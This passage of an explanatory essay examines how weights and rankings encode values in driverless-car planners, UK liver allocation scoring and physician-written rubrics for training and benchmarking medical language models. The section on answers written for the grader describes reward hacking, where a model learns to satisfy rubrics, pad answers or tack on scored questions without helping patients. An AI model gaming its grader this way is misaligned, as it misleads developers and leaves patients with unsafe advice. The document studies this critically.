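Neither passing wide nor passing close ranks above the other, because each does worse on one rule without doing better on a higher one. Waiting ranks above both because it breaks only the lowest-ranked rule. The car would therefore follow the cyclist for miles, even with an empty road ahead, when most human drivers would briefly cross the line.

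Leaving rules unranked means developers don't have to invent a priority that nobody has argued for, and somebody with more authority can add one later. If a city decides that giving the cyclist room matters more than not crossing the centre line, passing wide becomes better than passing close, and waiting is still better than either. Censi and colleagues work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. Ranking two unranked rules is one such change, because it settles open comparisons without reversing any settled ones. Until somebody adds the ranking, though, the car still has to act when it can only pass wide or pass close, and an arbitrary feature of the software may determine which it does.

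nuTonomy's use of rulebooks is good evidence that engineers can build them into a working car. It is no evidence that the company ranked the rules correctly.

### Adding up the risks of a manoeuvre

The alternative is to put everything on one scale. Geisslinger and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, aim to distribute risk fairly among road users. They designed their planner to follow 20 recommendations from a European Commission expert group, and to work in ordinary traffic as well as in rare dilemmas. A planner of this type generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to each person on each path and chooses the path with the lowest cost. In outline, the cost *J* of a path *u* is a weighted sum:

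*J*(*u*) = *w*₁ × total risk + *w*₂ × inequality of risk + *w*₃ × risk to the worst-off person + *w*₄ × a term for responsibility

The responsibility term lets the planner take account of who created the danger. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ determine how much each consideration counts.

Invented figures for the same cyclist show what the weights do. Leaving out responsibility, suppose that the risks, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

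| Path | Risk to car's passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Difference | Worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

A planner that minimizes only total risk passes close, because 6 is less than 7. With all three weights equal to 1, the weighted total is 15 for passing close and 12 for passing wide, so the planner passes wide. In general, it passes close only if *w*₁ is greater than 3*w*₂ + *w*₃. An engineer who adjusts these weights for a smoother ride also decides how much risk to move from a passenger to a cyclist.

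Simulations can show how a given set of weights distributes risk, but they can't determine which distribution is fair. The weights could come from surveys of whom the public or experts think a car should spare, but these surveys have problems of their own.

Designers also have to decide whose risk a planner considers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) discusses a planner based on four ethical principles and notes that existing planners do not account for different road users' perspectives on risk. It proposes a planner that can switch between these perspectives. In the example above, a planner that minimised only the passenger's risk would pass close to the cyclist, while one that minimised only the cyclist's risk would pass wide, even before anyone had set a weight. This choice is easy to overlook because engineers naturally start from the risk to the vehicle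 itself.

### The liver score and its purpose

Organ allocation provides a test of such numbers on real patients. The UK has too few donor livers for everyone who needs one, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) sets out three goals that the health service considered for sharing them:

- Need, which puts the sickest patients first so that fewer die waiting.
- Utility, which puts first those likely to live longest after a transplant.
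- Benefit, which puts first those who would gain the most extra life from it.

Each allocation rule would pick a different person. A working group set up in 2013 looked for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. It recommended allocating by benefit, and a national scheme began in March 2018.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains how the Transplant Benefit Score is calculated. One statistical model predicts how long a patient will live without a transplant, and another predicts how long they will live with the liver on offer. The score is the second figure minus the first. The current policy lists 16 characteristics of the patient, including age, blood tests and any tumours, and six of the donor. Earlier descriptions list 28 in total. The patient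 with the highest score gets the offer, and the service calculates scores to five decimal places to avoid ties.

The models are a form of regression, a standard statistical technique, and people disagree about whether to call them AI. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call them AI in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* because the score comes from optimisation on data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work out in their heads. A reader objected that calling such regression AI is "itself a kind of snake oil", and that the previous system also used a statistical formula. The reader has a point about the label, but the case is relevant to AI either way, because developers of any predictive system have to choose what it should predict, and the liver score went wrong at this step. A neural network trained on the same target would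 have had the same fault, even if its predictions were more accurate.

### What a five-year limit did

The score counts survival only up to five years. Its developers chose this period because the data were readily available, while longer follow-up was not. An invented example shows how the limit can reverse a ranking:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
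| Survival with a transplant | 40 years | 12 years |
| Full gain | 37 years | 11 years |
| Gain counted up to five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The younger patient would gain more than three times as much life but gets half the older patient's score. In this example, the younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 14 years. With a ten-year limit, the older patient would still come first, by nine years to seven.

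A patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme started. It wrote that the cap understated younger people's gain and left out the extra years that a young person loses by dying.

The effect on real predictions was large. In a 2024 modelling study, Attia and colleagues combined records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit with synthetic data and compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill on standard measures, but the median score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, whereas predicted survival without one was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger.

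Almost all of the gap between the age groups therefore comes from the "without a transplant" side. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected post-transplant survival within the cap is around four and a half years. As a result, the score mostly measured need, although it was designed to combine need with benefit.

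This also means the age gap is not simply an error. If older patients really do die sooner without a transplant, a system that aims to prevent deaths on the waiting list should tend to put them first. However, according to the study, short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate.

Patients with cancer had a different problem, because the score predicted that they would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer. They rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to the problem in the *Lancet*. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that it arose because the developers used separate models for the two groups, based on different sets of patients. Each model could look sensible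 by itself, and the fault appeared only when somebody compared the predictions for one imaginary patient with and without cancer. Defenders of the score replied that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't explain why cancer itself should lengthen a patient's predicted survival.

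Smaller technical choices also mattered. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper on updating the score, reports that unexpected results led staff to examine, and then change, the year of registration the model used as its baseline. The service updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

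Public information about the score focused on the characteristics used to calculate it. Narayanan and colleagues argue that what a system predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs. Someone checking the list of characteristics for unfair items might have objected to age, but could not have discovered the five-year cap from that list.

### The transplant service's reply and the review

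In November 2023, the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, no doctor could override it, and patients could not appeal. One consultant told the newspaper that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

NHS Blood and Transplant said it was incorrect to claim that nobody under 40 could receive a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received livers by other routes. It was therefore not impossible for younger patients to receive a liver through the score, but judging whether they had a fair chance would require comparing them with equally ill older patients. TechInformed cites BBC figures that younger people waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

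The service also had evidence that the scheme was meeting its aims. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after a transplant did not get worse. But the scheme introduced the score and replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

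All these measures could have improved while younger patients lost out, because none of them records the years of life lost with each death. They also leave out what patients suffer while waiting, and the score gives that suffering no weight. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked the service to include quality of life in the score, review the weight given to age and explain the calculation openly. PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's thirties or forties. One patient, who received a transplant at 27, described planning to end their life if things got any worse on the waiting list.

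A formal review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft report in September 2025, describes recommendations for a simpler score based on need, with quality of life included and extra points for some diagnoses. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable, and patients would get an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that its implementation would be led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who had co-written the letter about the cancer problem. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still uses the Transplant Benefit Score and includes age. PSC Support complains that some changes agreed under the old scheme have waited more than five years.

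Lengthening the time limit to 20 years would favour younger patients, because they have more years to gain, and would require predictions over periods with less evidence. The review's approach, a score based on need without unadjusted age, would treat a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with equally severe disease more alike, even if the younger patient stood to gain decades more. Better data would improve either approach, but people would still have to choose between them.

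### Weights compared with strict rankings

The liver scheme applies its score only after a strict ranking. Patients who will die soon without a transplant come first, followed by those with hepatoblastoma, a cancer that mainly affects children, and then people who need several organs. If a liver can be divided and a suitable child needs the smaller part, surgeons must split it, even if an adult needs the whole organ. Most adults come next, and a lottery decides which of two lists gets the liver. It has a 90% chance of going to the list ordered by score and a 10% chance of going to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who are ordered by waiting time. The lottery guarantees a share to people whose main problem is not the risk of death, because the score would handle their cases badly.

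Mixing methods in this way makes sense because weights and rankings have opposite weaknesses. With weights, enough small gains can outweigh a grave harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing cyclists more closely saves ten seconds, too little for any passenger to notice, on each of 100 million car journeys. That adds up to about 278,000 hours. If the planner's weights set an hour at £10 and avoiding one serious injury at £2 million, the time saved is worth about £2.8 million. The planner would therefore pass more closely even if that caused one extra serious injury, which might leave a cyclist permanently unable to walk.

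Some people will think this total settles the matter, since societies already accept some deaths in return for faster roads. Others will object that nobody should suffer a serious injury to save other people a few seconds each, however many people benefit. No finite value for an injury can fully meet this objection, because enough journeys would always outweigh it. Raising the value to £3 million, for example, would change the answer for 100 million journeys but not for 200 million.

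A strict ranking does satisfy it, but if avoiding injury always comes before saving time, any reduction in the risk of injury, however tiny, justifies any delay. A car that followed this rule literally would never set off. Developers can avoid the problem by ignoring risks below some level, such as one in a billion per journey, but that level is another number someone must choose. A tiny increase in risk can then cross the limit, turning a risk that was ignored into one that overrides everything ranked lower.

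A ranking can also put the wrong group first. The UK placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that doctors and families objected to children waiting five times longer than adults. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get significantly higher priority from the following week. The old order was at least easy to see and criticise, whereas patients and doctors needed statistical models to establish how much the liver score favoured older people.

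Weights can be just as visible if the people who set them publish them. According to a BMJ blog post, the United States has begun moving to a system that ranks patients by chosen factors, such as urgency and predicted survival, each with a stated weight. The post argues that algorithms are useful partly because they force people to make their values explicit. This helps only if the numbers come with reasons. The American score for the urgency of liver disease adds 1.33 points for female patients, which *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* criticises as lacking a biological justification and undermining the score's intended objectivity. Supporters see it as a correction for a formula that had underestimated how ill women were, and because the figure is public, both sides can at least argue about the same number.

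Publishing a weight doesn't help with considerations that nobody has managed to measure. Narayanan and colleagues point out that no committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for having drunk alcohol, whereas expected survival already has a unit. They see this as one reason automated systems tend to maximise a total. In triage and driving, as in liver allocation, the values that are easiest to count are likely to get weights first. Developers can protect some of the others with a strict rule or a reserved share, as the liver scheme does for variant syndromes, but only if somebody notices that those values are missing.

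## Standards written by practitioners as scoring criteria

Weights also shape how language models answer medical questions. Doctors write rubrics that give points for each thing a good answer should contain, and developers train a model to score as high as possible. A doctor who gives ten points to urgent advice and three to plain language makes the same kind of judgement as an engineer who sets a car's weights for risk.

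### From a doctor's comment to a trained model

Practitioners often start writing criteria by reviewing answers that a chatbot has already given. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes how physicians working with OpenAI review ChatGPT's answers, identify failures and develop criteria for judging the answers. Suppose a physician reads an answer about a baby's fever and objects that the chatbot never asked the baby's age. The objection becomes the criterion "asks the baby's age", which a grader can mark as met or not met. This criterion is a proxy for careful assessment, because a chatbot can ask the question and then ignore the reply.

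The grader is usually another language model, because marking ten criteria for each of 5,000 answers takes 50,000 judgements for each model tested, and training takes many more. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) both had a model answer each training question eight times. A grader scored the eight answers, and training made the model more likely to give answers like the better ones and less likely to give answers like the worse ones. This method compares each answer only with the other seven, so a poor answer becomes more likely if the rest are worse.

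Developers also use the scores outside training. Before releasing a model, they run it through a set of test conversations and compare its score with that of the model it will replace.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of this kind, in May 2025. 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, about ten per conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that marking each answer against criteria written by physicians is a very good way to do such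 evaluations.

HealthBench has already lost much of its use for comparing the best models. In early results from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 out of 100 and the later model o3 scored 59.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 56.9 for the much newer GPT-6 Astra, or 58.3 after adjusting for answer length, though few people would conclude that o3 gives better medical advice. OpenAI attributes this to HealthBench approaching a "noise ceiling", where score differences between strong models are no longer a good indication of their quality. The InclusionMed Collaboration, a group outside OpenAI, ran eight models on HealthBench for *InclusionMed* (2026) and left the benchmark out of its index because the scores did not separate the models well enough.

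In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks based on clinicians' questions about consultations, documentation and research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and the criteria for scoring answers went through several levels of physician review. About a third of the tasks come from doctors who were trying to make models fail, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when used inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

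By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 64.7, which OpenAI corrected from the 63.4 it announced at launch. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives OpenAI's scores for competing models, including 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for its successor, Fable 5.1, and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### An emergency answer that scores 44%

To score an answer, the grader adds up the points for the criteria it meets, including negative points for harmful content. It then divides the sum by the most points that an answer could earn:

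score = Σ *mⱼpⱼ* / Σ max(*pⱼ*, 0)

Here *pⱼ* is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *mⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. A model's overall score is its average score across all conversations.

In an invented case, a user writes that their lips have swollen after eating prawns and that they feel faint. The doctors' rubric gives an answer 10 points for telling the user to go to hospital now, 5 for asking about breathing and 3 for plain language, and deducts 8 for saying that waiting is safe. The maximum score is 18.

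| What the answer does | Points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the user to hospital, asks about breathing and uses plain language | 18 | 100% |
| Sends the user to hospital, but in jargon and without asking about breathing | 10 | 56% |
| Does all three good things, then adds that waiting until morning is safe | 10 | 56% |
| Asks about breathing in plain language and never mentions hospital | 8 | 44% |
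| Asks about breathing in plain language and says that waiting is safe | 0 | 0% |

The answer that never mentions hospital scores 44%, although the user may die. Averaging hides this further. Suppose one model gives that answer in 100 such emergencies, while another gives 44 perfect answers and 56 that score zero. Both average 44%, although only the second model sends anyone to hospital, 44 people in total.

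The same rubric can also mislead training. Suppose none of the eight sampled answers mentions hospital. One asks about breathing and uses plain language, and the others do at most one of these. That answer scores only 44%, but it is the best in its group, so training makes the model more likely to give it.

Giving hospital advice more points helps, but slowly. If it is worth *w* points, an answer that leaves it out but meets the other two criteria scores 8/(*w* + 8), which is below 10% only when *w* is greater than 72. An answer that gives only the hospital advice, and gives it in jargon, then scores over 90%, so the model gets little reward for learning to ask about breathing.

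Results by topic suggest that real models can be much better at sounding helpful than at being safe. *InclusionMed* ran 22 models on the 525 tasks of HealthBench Professional, eight times each, and broke down the scores of the ten models that did best in its overall index. All ten scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decisions. Five of them show how far apart the scores can be:

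| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came third of the ten on communication but seventh on safety and ethics. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would not see this. Some categories may be harder because they contain different tasks, but that would not explain why the gap is 20 points for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Kimi.

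### Criteria that an answer must pass

A rubric can make some criteria compulsory. In the prawn case, an answer would score zero if it didn't tell the user to go to hospital or if it said that waiting was safe. All other answers would be scored as before. The 44% answer would therefore score zero, as would the one that gave good advice but also contradicted it.

PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, has AI systems carry out 100 tasks in a simulated health record, with 670 checks in total. A system succeeds at a task only if it passes every check. If a task had seven checks and a model passed each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed only 48% of the time. Requiring every check to pass makes sense where one wrong order can spoil the rest of the work, but it means that a badly written note fails a task just as the wrong drug does.

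A less drastic option is to require a minimum number of criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. They argue that average scores reward answers that get scattered details right but leave out key safety checks. Their alternative score gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. An answer that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least ten, gets (*s* − 9)/21, so meeting 12 earns 14%, where a simple average would give 40%. The 11 models they tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but got only 17.8% to 32.9% on the new score.

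An answer missing the hospital advice could still pass, because all 30 criteria count equally and it could reach the minimum on minor ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave severity weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

For safety-critical decisions, the rubric instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) require an item checking that the answer makes no dangerous recommendation. That item would catch "waiting is safe", but the 44% answer would pass because it makes no recommendation at all. An emergency rubric therefore needs a compulsory criterion for what the answer must say as well as one for what it must not say.

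Compulsory criteria can cause two problems in training. A model trained only on emergencies can pass by sending everyone to hospital, so the rubrics for colds and indigestion need a criterion against needless referrals. The model can also be left with nothing to learn from, because if all eight sampled answers fail, they all score zero and none ranks above the others. Developers could avoid this by training on points and using the compulsory criteria to decide whether a model is fit for release.

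A mistake by the grader also matters more when a criterion is compulsory. If the grader overlooks the hospital advice in an otherwise perfect answer, the score falls to zero, compared with 44% under the points system. But few criteria are compulsory, so a developer can afford to have doctors check how the grader marks them.

### OpenAI's guides for sensitive conversations

OpenAI used a related method for conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps:

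1. Map the types of harm that could occur.
2. Measure them with tests, real conversations and research on users.
3. Review the definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety.
4. Train the model and change the product to reduce the harm.
5. Measure again, and repeat if necessary.

OpenAI writes detailed guides, called "taxonomies", that explain how to recognise a sensitive conversation and what desired and undesired answers look like. The taxonomy on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use of a chatbot from signs that somebody is becoming attached to it at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being.

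More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated or analysed the model's answers, or gave general advice. They seem to have had less control over the standards than the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria, since OpenAI drew up the definitions and outside experts reviewed them.

One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how much can depend on who writes such a guide. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The reply encourages them to value human company, but first says "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me". The practitioners in Iftikhar and colleagues' study objected to chatbots that claim to have feelings, so they might well have marked this answer as deceptive empathy.

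OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-5 with an automated grader, which scored its answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers in total to compare the new model with older ones.

| Conversations about | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
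| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' figures in the last column are not comparable with the automated scores, so the lower figures do not show that clinicians found less improvement. The automated scores are shares of answers that comply with the taxonomies, while the clinicians' figures are percentage reductions in bad answers. A rise from 27% to 92% compliance means that non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

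Even 89% and 39% don't measure the same change, because the automated test compares the new model with the GPT-5 of August 2025 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The different baselines could explain the gap. If GPT-4o would have complied in 87% of the automated test's conversations, the non-compliant share would have fallen from 13% to 8%, a reduction of 38%, which is almost exactly what the clinicians found. Other possible explanations are that the clinicians were stricter than the automated grader or that their conversations were harder. OpenAI's announcement gives no automated score for GPT-4o and no clinicians' rating of the August model, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

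The 27% should also be treated with caution because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. If it found them by looking for the August model's failures, that model scored low partly because of how the test was made, and almost any other model would have done better. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, for which it made separate estimates from live conversations.

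The clinicians' figure of a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%, and anyone deciding whether the model is safe enough needs to know which. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers.

OpenAI has since changed its tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it used simulated users who respond to the model's messages, and it graded every message from the model instead of only the last one. This can catch a model that responds safely at first but gives in to the user later. But the published score is the share of messages that are safe, so a conversation with one dangerous message out of 50 still scores 98%. For users in crisis, the share of conversations with no dangerous messages would be a more useful measure.

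### Standards that can be reused

Writing new criteria for every conversation takes a lot of expert time. Two projects published in 2026 tried to turn criteria for individual conversations into a shorter list that applies to many.

For ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues started with 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians judged which answer was better, and GPT-5.1 used the majority view to draft a rubric. One physician then suggested changes and another checked them, repeating this until both agreed, which took at most three rounds. The work involved 111 physicians and cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 per rubric. That is cheap, but it works out at under five and a half minutes of physicians' time per question, which is little time for several people to read two answers and correct a list of up to 20 items.

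The researchers then sorted the rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, and grouped similar criteria. They worked with physicians to distil these into 119 "principles", which are closer to value-judgement standards than to principles such as autonomy. Under one of them, the model should respond to a possible emergency by calmly explaining how serious it could be, listing the next steps in order and saying when and where to seek care. For a new question, GPT-5.1 selects the relevant principles and turns them into 7 to 20 specific rubric items. The researchers used this method to produce rubrics for another 16,872 questions without having physicians write them.

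They trained a small model on each kind of rubric and tested it on HealthBench, on the harder part of HealthBench and on the safety and ethics questions of another medical test:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
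| Made from the 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Made from the principles, with the extra questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

With the extra questions, a larger model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 15.0 to 33.4, above o3 (31.6) but below Baichuan-M2, a specialised medical model (34.7).

The table is good evidence for reusable standards, because rubrics made from the principles did about as well as those that physicians had revised for each question. The case for the physicians' revisions is weaker. Most of the improvement on the hard questions came from GPT-5.1's unrevised drafts, and the revisions were associated with a lower score on safety and ethics. Such small differences may be due to chance. The drafts also reflected some medical judgement, since GPT-5.1 knew which answer the physicians preferred. Still, the results suggest that choosing the better of two answers may be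 a more efficient use of a doctor's time than editing a list of criteria.

Yang and colleagues at the health company Optum needed even less expert time for Health-SCORE because they reused HealthBench's criteria. They took the criteria for tasks involving health data, such as summarising laboratory results, grouped those that tested for the same problem, and wrote one general criterion for each group. For instance, separate criteria about invented patient details and invented laboratory results became a single criterion against making up clinical information. This left 29 criteria, from which a language model selects the relevant ones for each question, 11.5 on average.

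| | HealthBench | ClinAlign | Health-SCORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the list | 48,562 criteria | 119 principles | 29 criteria |
| Experts' work | 262 physicians wrote criteria for each conversation | 111 physicians revised AI drafts, at a cost of about $15,000 | Reuses HealthBench's physicians' work |
| How it fits a new question | Physicians have to write new criteria | AI writes specific items from the matching principles | AI selects from the general criteria |

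The shorter lists take less work to apply but lose detail. A criterion written for one case can check that an answer gives the patient's creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, while a general criterion can only check whether the answer contains made-up information. ClinAlign keeps more of the detail because it writes new items for each question, but it is possible that no physician will ever read them. In tests, Health-SCORE's general criteria worked nearly as well for training as HealthBench's own. It was important to select the relevant criteria for each question. One small model scored 5% on the health data tasks with all 29 criteria and 35% with only the selected ones.

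Health-SCORE also drops the weights. Meeting a positive criterion earns one point and meeting a negative one loses a point, however serious the criterion is. In the prawn case, an answer that asked about breathing in plain language would meet two of the three positive criteria, while one that only told the user, in jargon, to go to hospital would meet one. If the total is divided by three, they score 67% and 33%. With the doctors' weights, they scored 44% and 56%, so removing the weights would train the model to prefer the answer that doesn't send the user to hospital. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal points ignore severity and suggest adding weights in future work. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, uses weights from −20 to +20, and physicians can request changes to them until they approve the rubric.

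### Answers written for the grader

A model trained on a rubric may learn to score well instead of helping the patient. For example, it could end every answer with "Are you having any trouble breathing?" and earn points for the question even when the user asked about a sprained ankle. Lyu and colleagues think that vague criteria encourage this, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model may neglect clinically important things that no criterion measures.

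A preliminary experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows that a model can learn to satisfy scoring rubrics without getting better at answering medical questions. They had GPT-5.1 write answers designed to satisfy the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions, then trained a small model to imitate those answers. The small model's score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other HealthBench questions.

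To check whether a model has merely memorised a rubric, researchers usually test it on questions and criteria that it did not see in training. The later ClinAlign models trained on other questions and still improved on HealthBench. Yang and colleagues scored their models with criteria that doctors had written for individual cases, including those of CSEDB, a separate Chinese test. This makes memorisation unlikely. But an AI grader marked both the tests and the training answers, so the models could have learned habits that AI graders tend to score highly, such as sounding thorough.

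The AI grader that Lyu and colleagues used in training disagreed with GPT-4.1 on about one criterion in eight. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) collects 9,217 scores that physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models, so that researchers can compare AI graders with doctors. High agreement with the doctors is reassuring but not sufficient. Training favors answers that score well, so it will tend to push the model toward cases where the grader is too generous, even if these are rare in ordinary answers. A more direct check is to have doctors mark the trained model's answers, as OpenAI did with 1,800 answers on mental health.

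### Long answers

Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and rubrics rarely deduct points for wasting the reader's time. Doctors write shorter answers. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases, and other physicians found that the answers met only about ten of the 30 criteria on average. Some of the missing items may have been real omissions, but a doctor who covered all 30 would probably have written more than most patients want to read. This effect of length is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that models outperform doctors on HealthBench Professional, where the physicians scored 43.7.

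OpenAI applies a length penalty to scores on HealthBench Professional. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every further 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so OpenAI subtracted 1,185/500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and it lost 5.4 points.

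The penalty makes comparisons between models fairer. Astra's lead over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can't be due to length, because its answers were slightly shorter and its score was higher even before the adjustment. But the penalty is too small to stop padding from raising a single answer's score. In the prawn case, meeting the three-point criterion for plain language adds 3/18, or almost 17 points out of 100. An answer could use another 5,600 characters to meet it and still gain points overall. A fixed penalty is also the same for useful explanation and filler, and it doesn't account for the advice to go to hospital coming in the ninth paragraph. A criterion that requires urgent advice in the first sentence would address the delay directly.

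### Developers who mark their own work

OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and used its own model, GPT-5.4, to grade the answers when it compared its models with competitors' models. OpenAI's models scored highest. The grader might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and a company has an incentive to prefer a test on which its models do well.

In OpenAI's defence, The Decoder notes that the test is public and that OpenAI's models also lead some independent rankings. Anyone can rerun the older HealthBench with code from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, including the part that checks the grader. Outsiders have also run HealthBench Professional. In *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest safety and ethics score of the ten models compared, so OpenAI's good results on its own test don't seem to depend on who runs it. These outsiders are not entirely disinterested either, as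 many of InclusionMed's collaborators work at Ant Group, a Chinese company whose researchers also developed ClinAlign.

Which test a company chooses may matter more than how it runs the test. In the same study's overall index, which combines HealthBench Professional with four other tests, GPT-6 Astra came fourth, behind Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It was strongest at reasoning but much weaker than those three at carrying out tasks, such as working in a health record. A company can therefore report its results honestly and still give a flattering picture by reporting the tests that suit its model.

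OpenAI keeps the mental health tests for internal use, so outsiders can't check whether the 92% figure is right or whether the taxonomies behind it are any good. They can only test the finished product, as researchers have done with ChatGPT Health.

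## Whose judgement the standard records

Doctors who write a rubric make two kinds of judgement. They know which symptoms suggest a heart attack, which justifies the points they give for urgent advice. They also decide how far a chatbot should risk upsetting a user to correct a delusion, and medical training doesn't obviously entitle them to decide that for every user.

### Knowing best and being entitled to decide

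Expertise here means knowing what will happen to a patient, such as how long they are likely to live with and without treatment. Authority means having the right to decide which outcome matters more. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) has his short version of the objection: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this alone gives them any right to rule.

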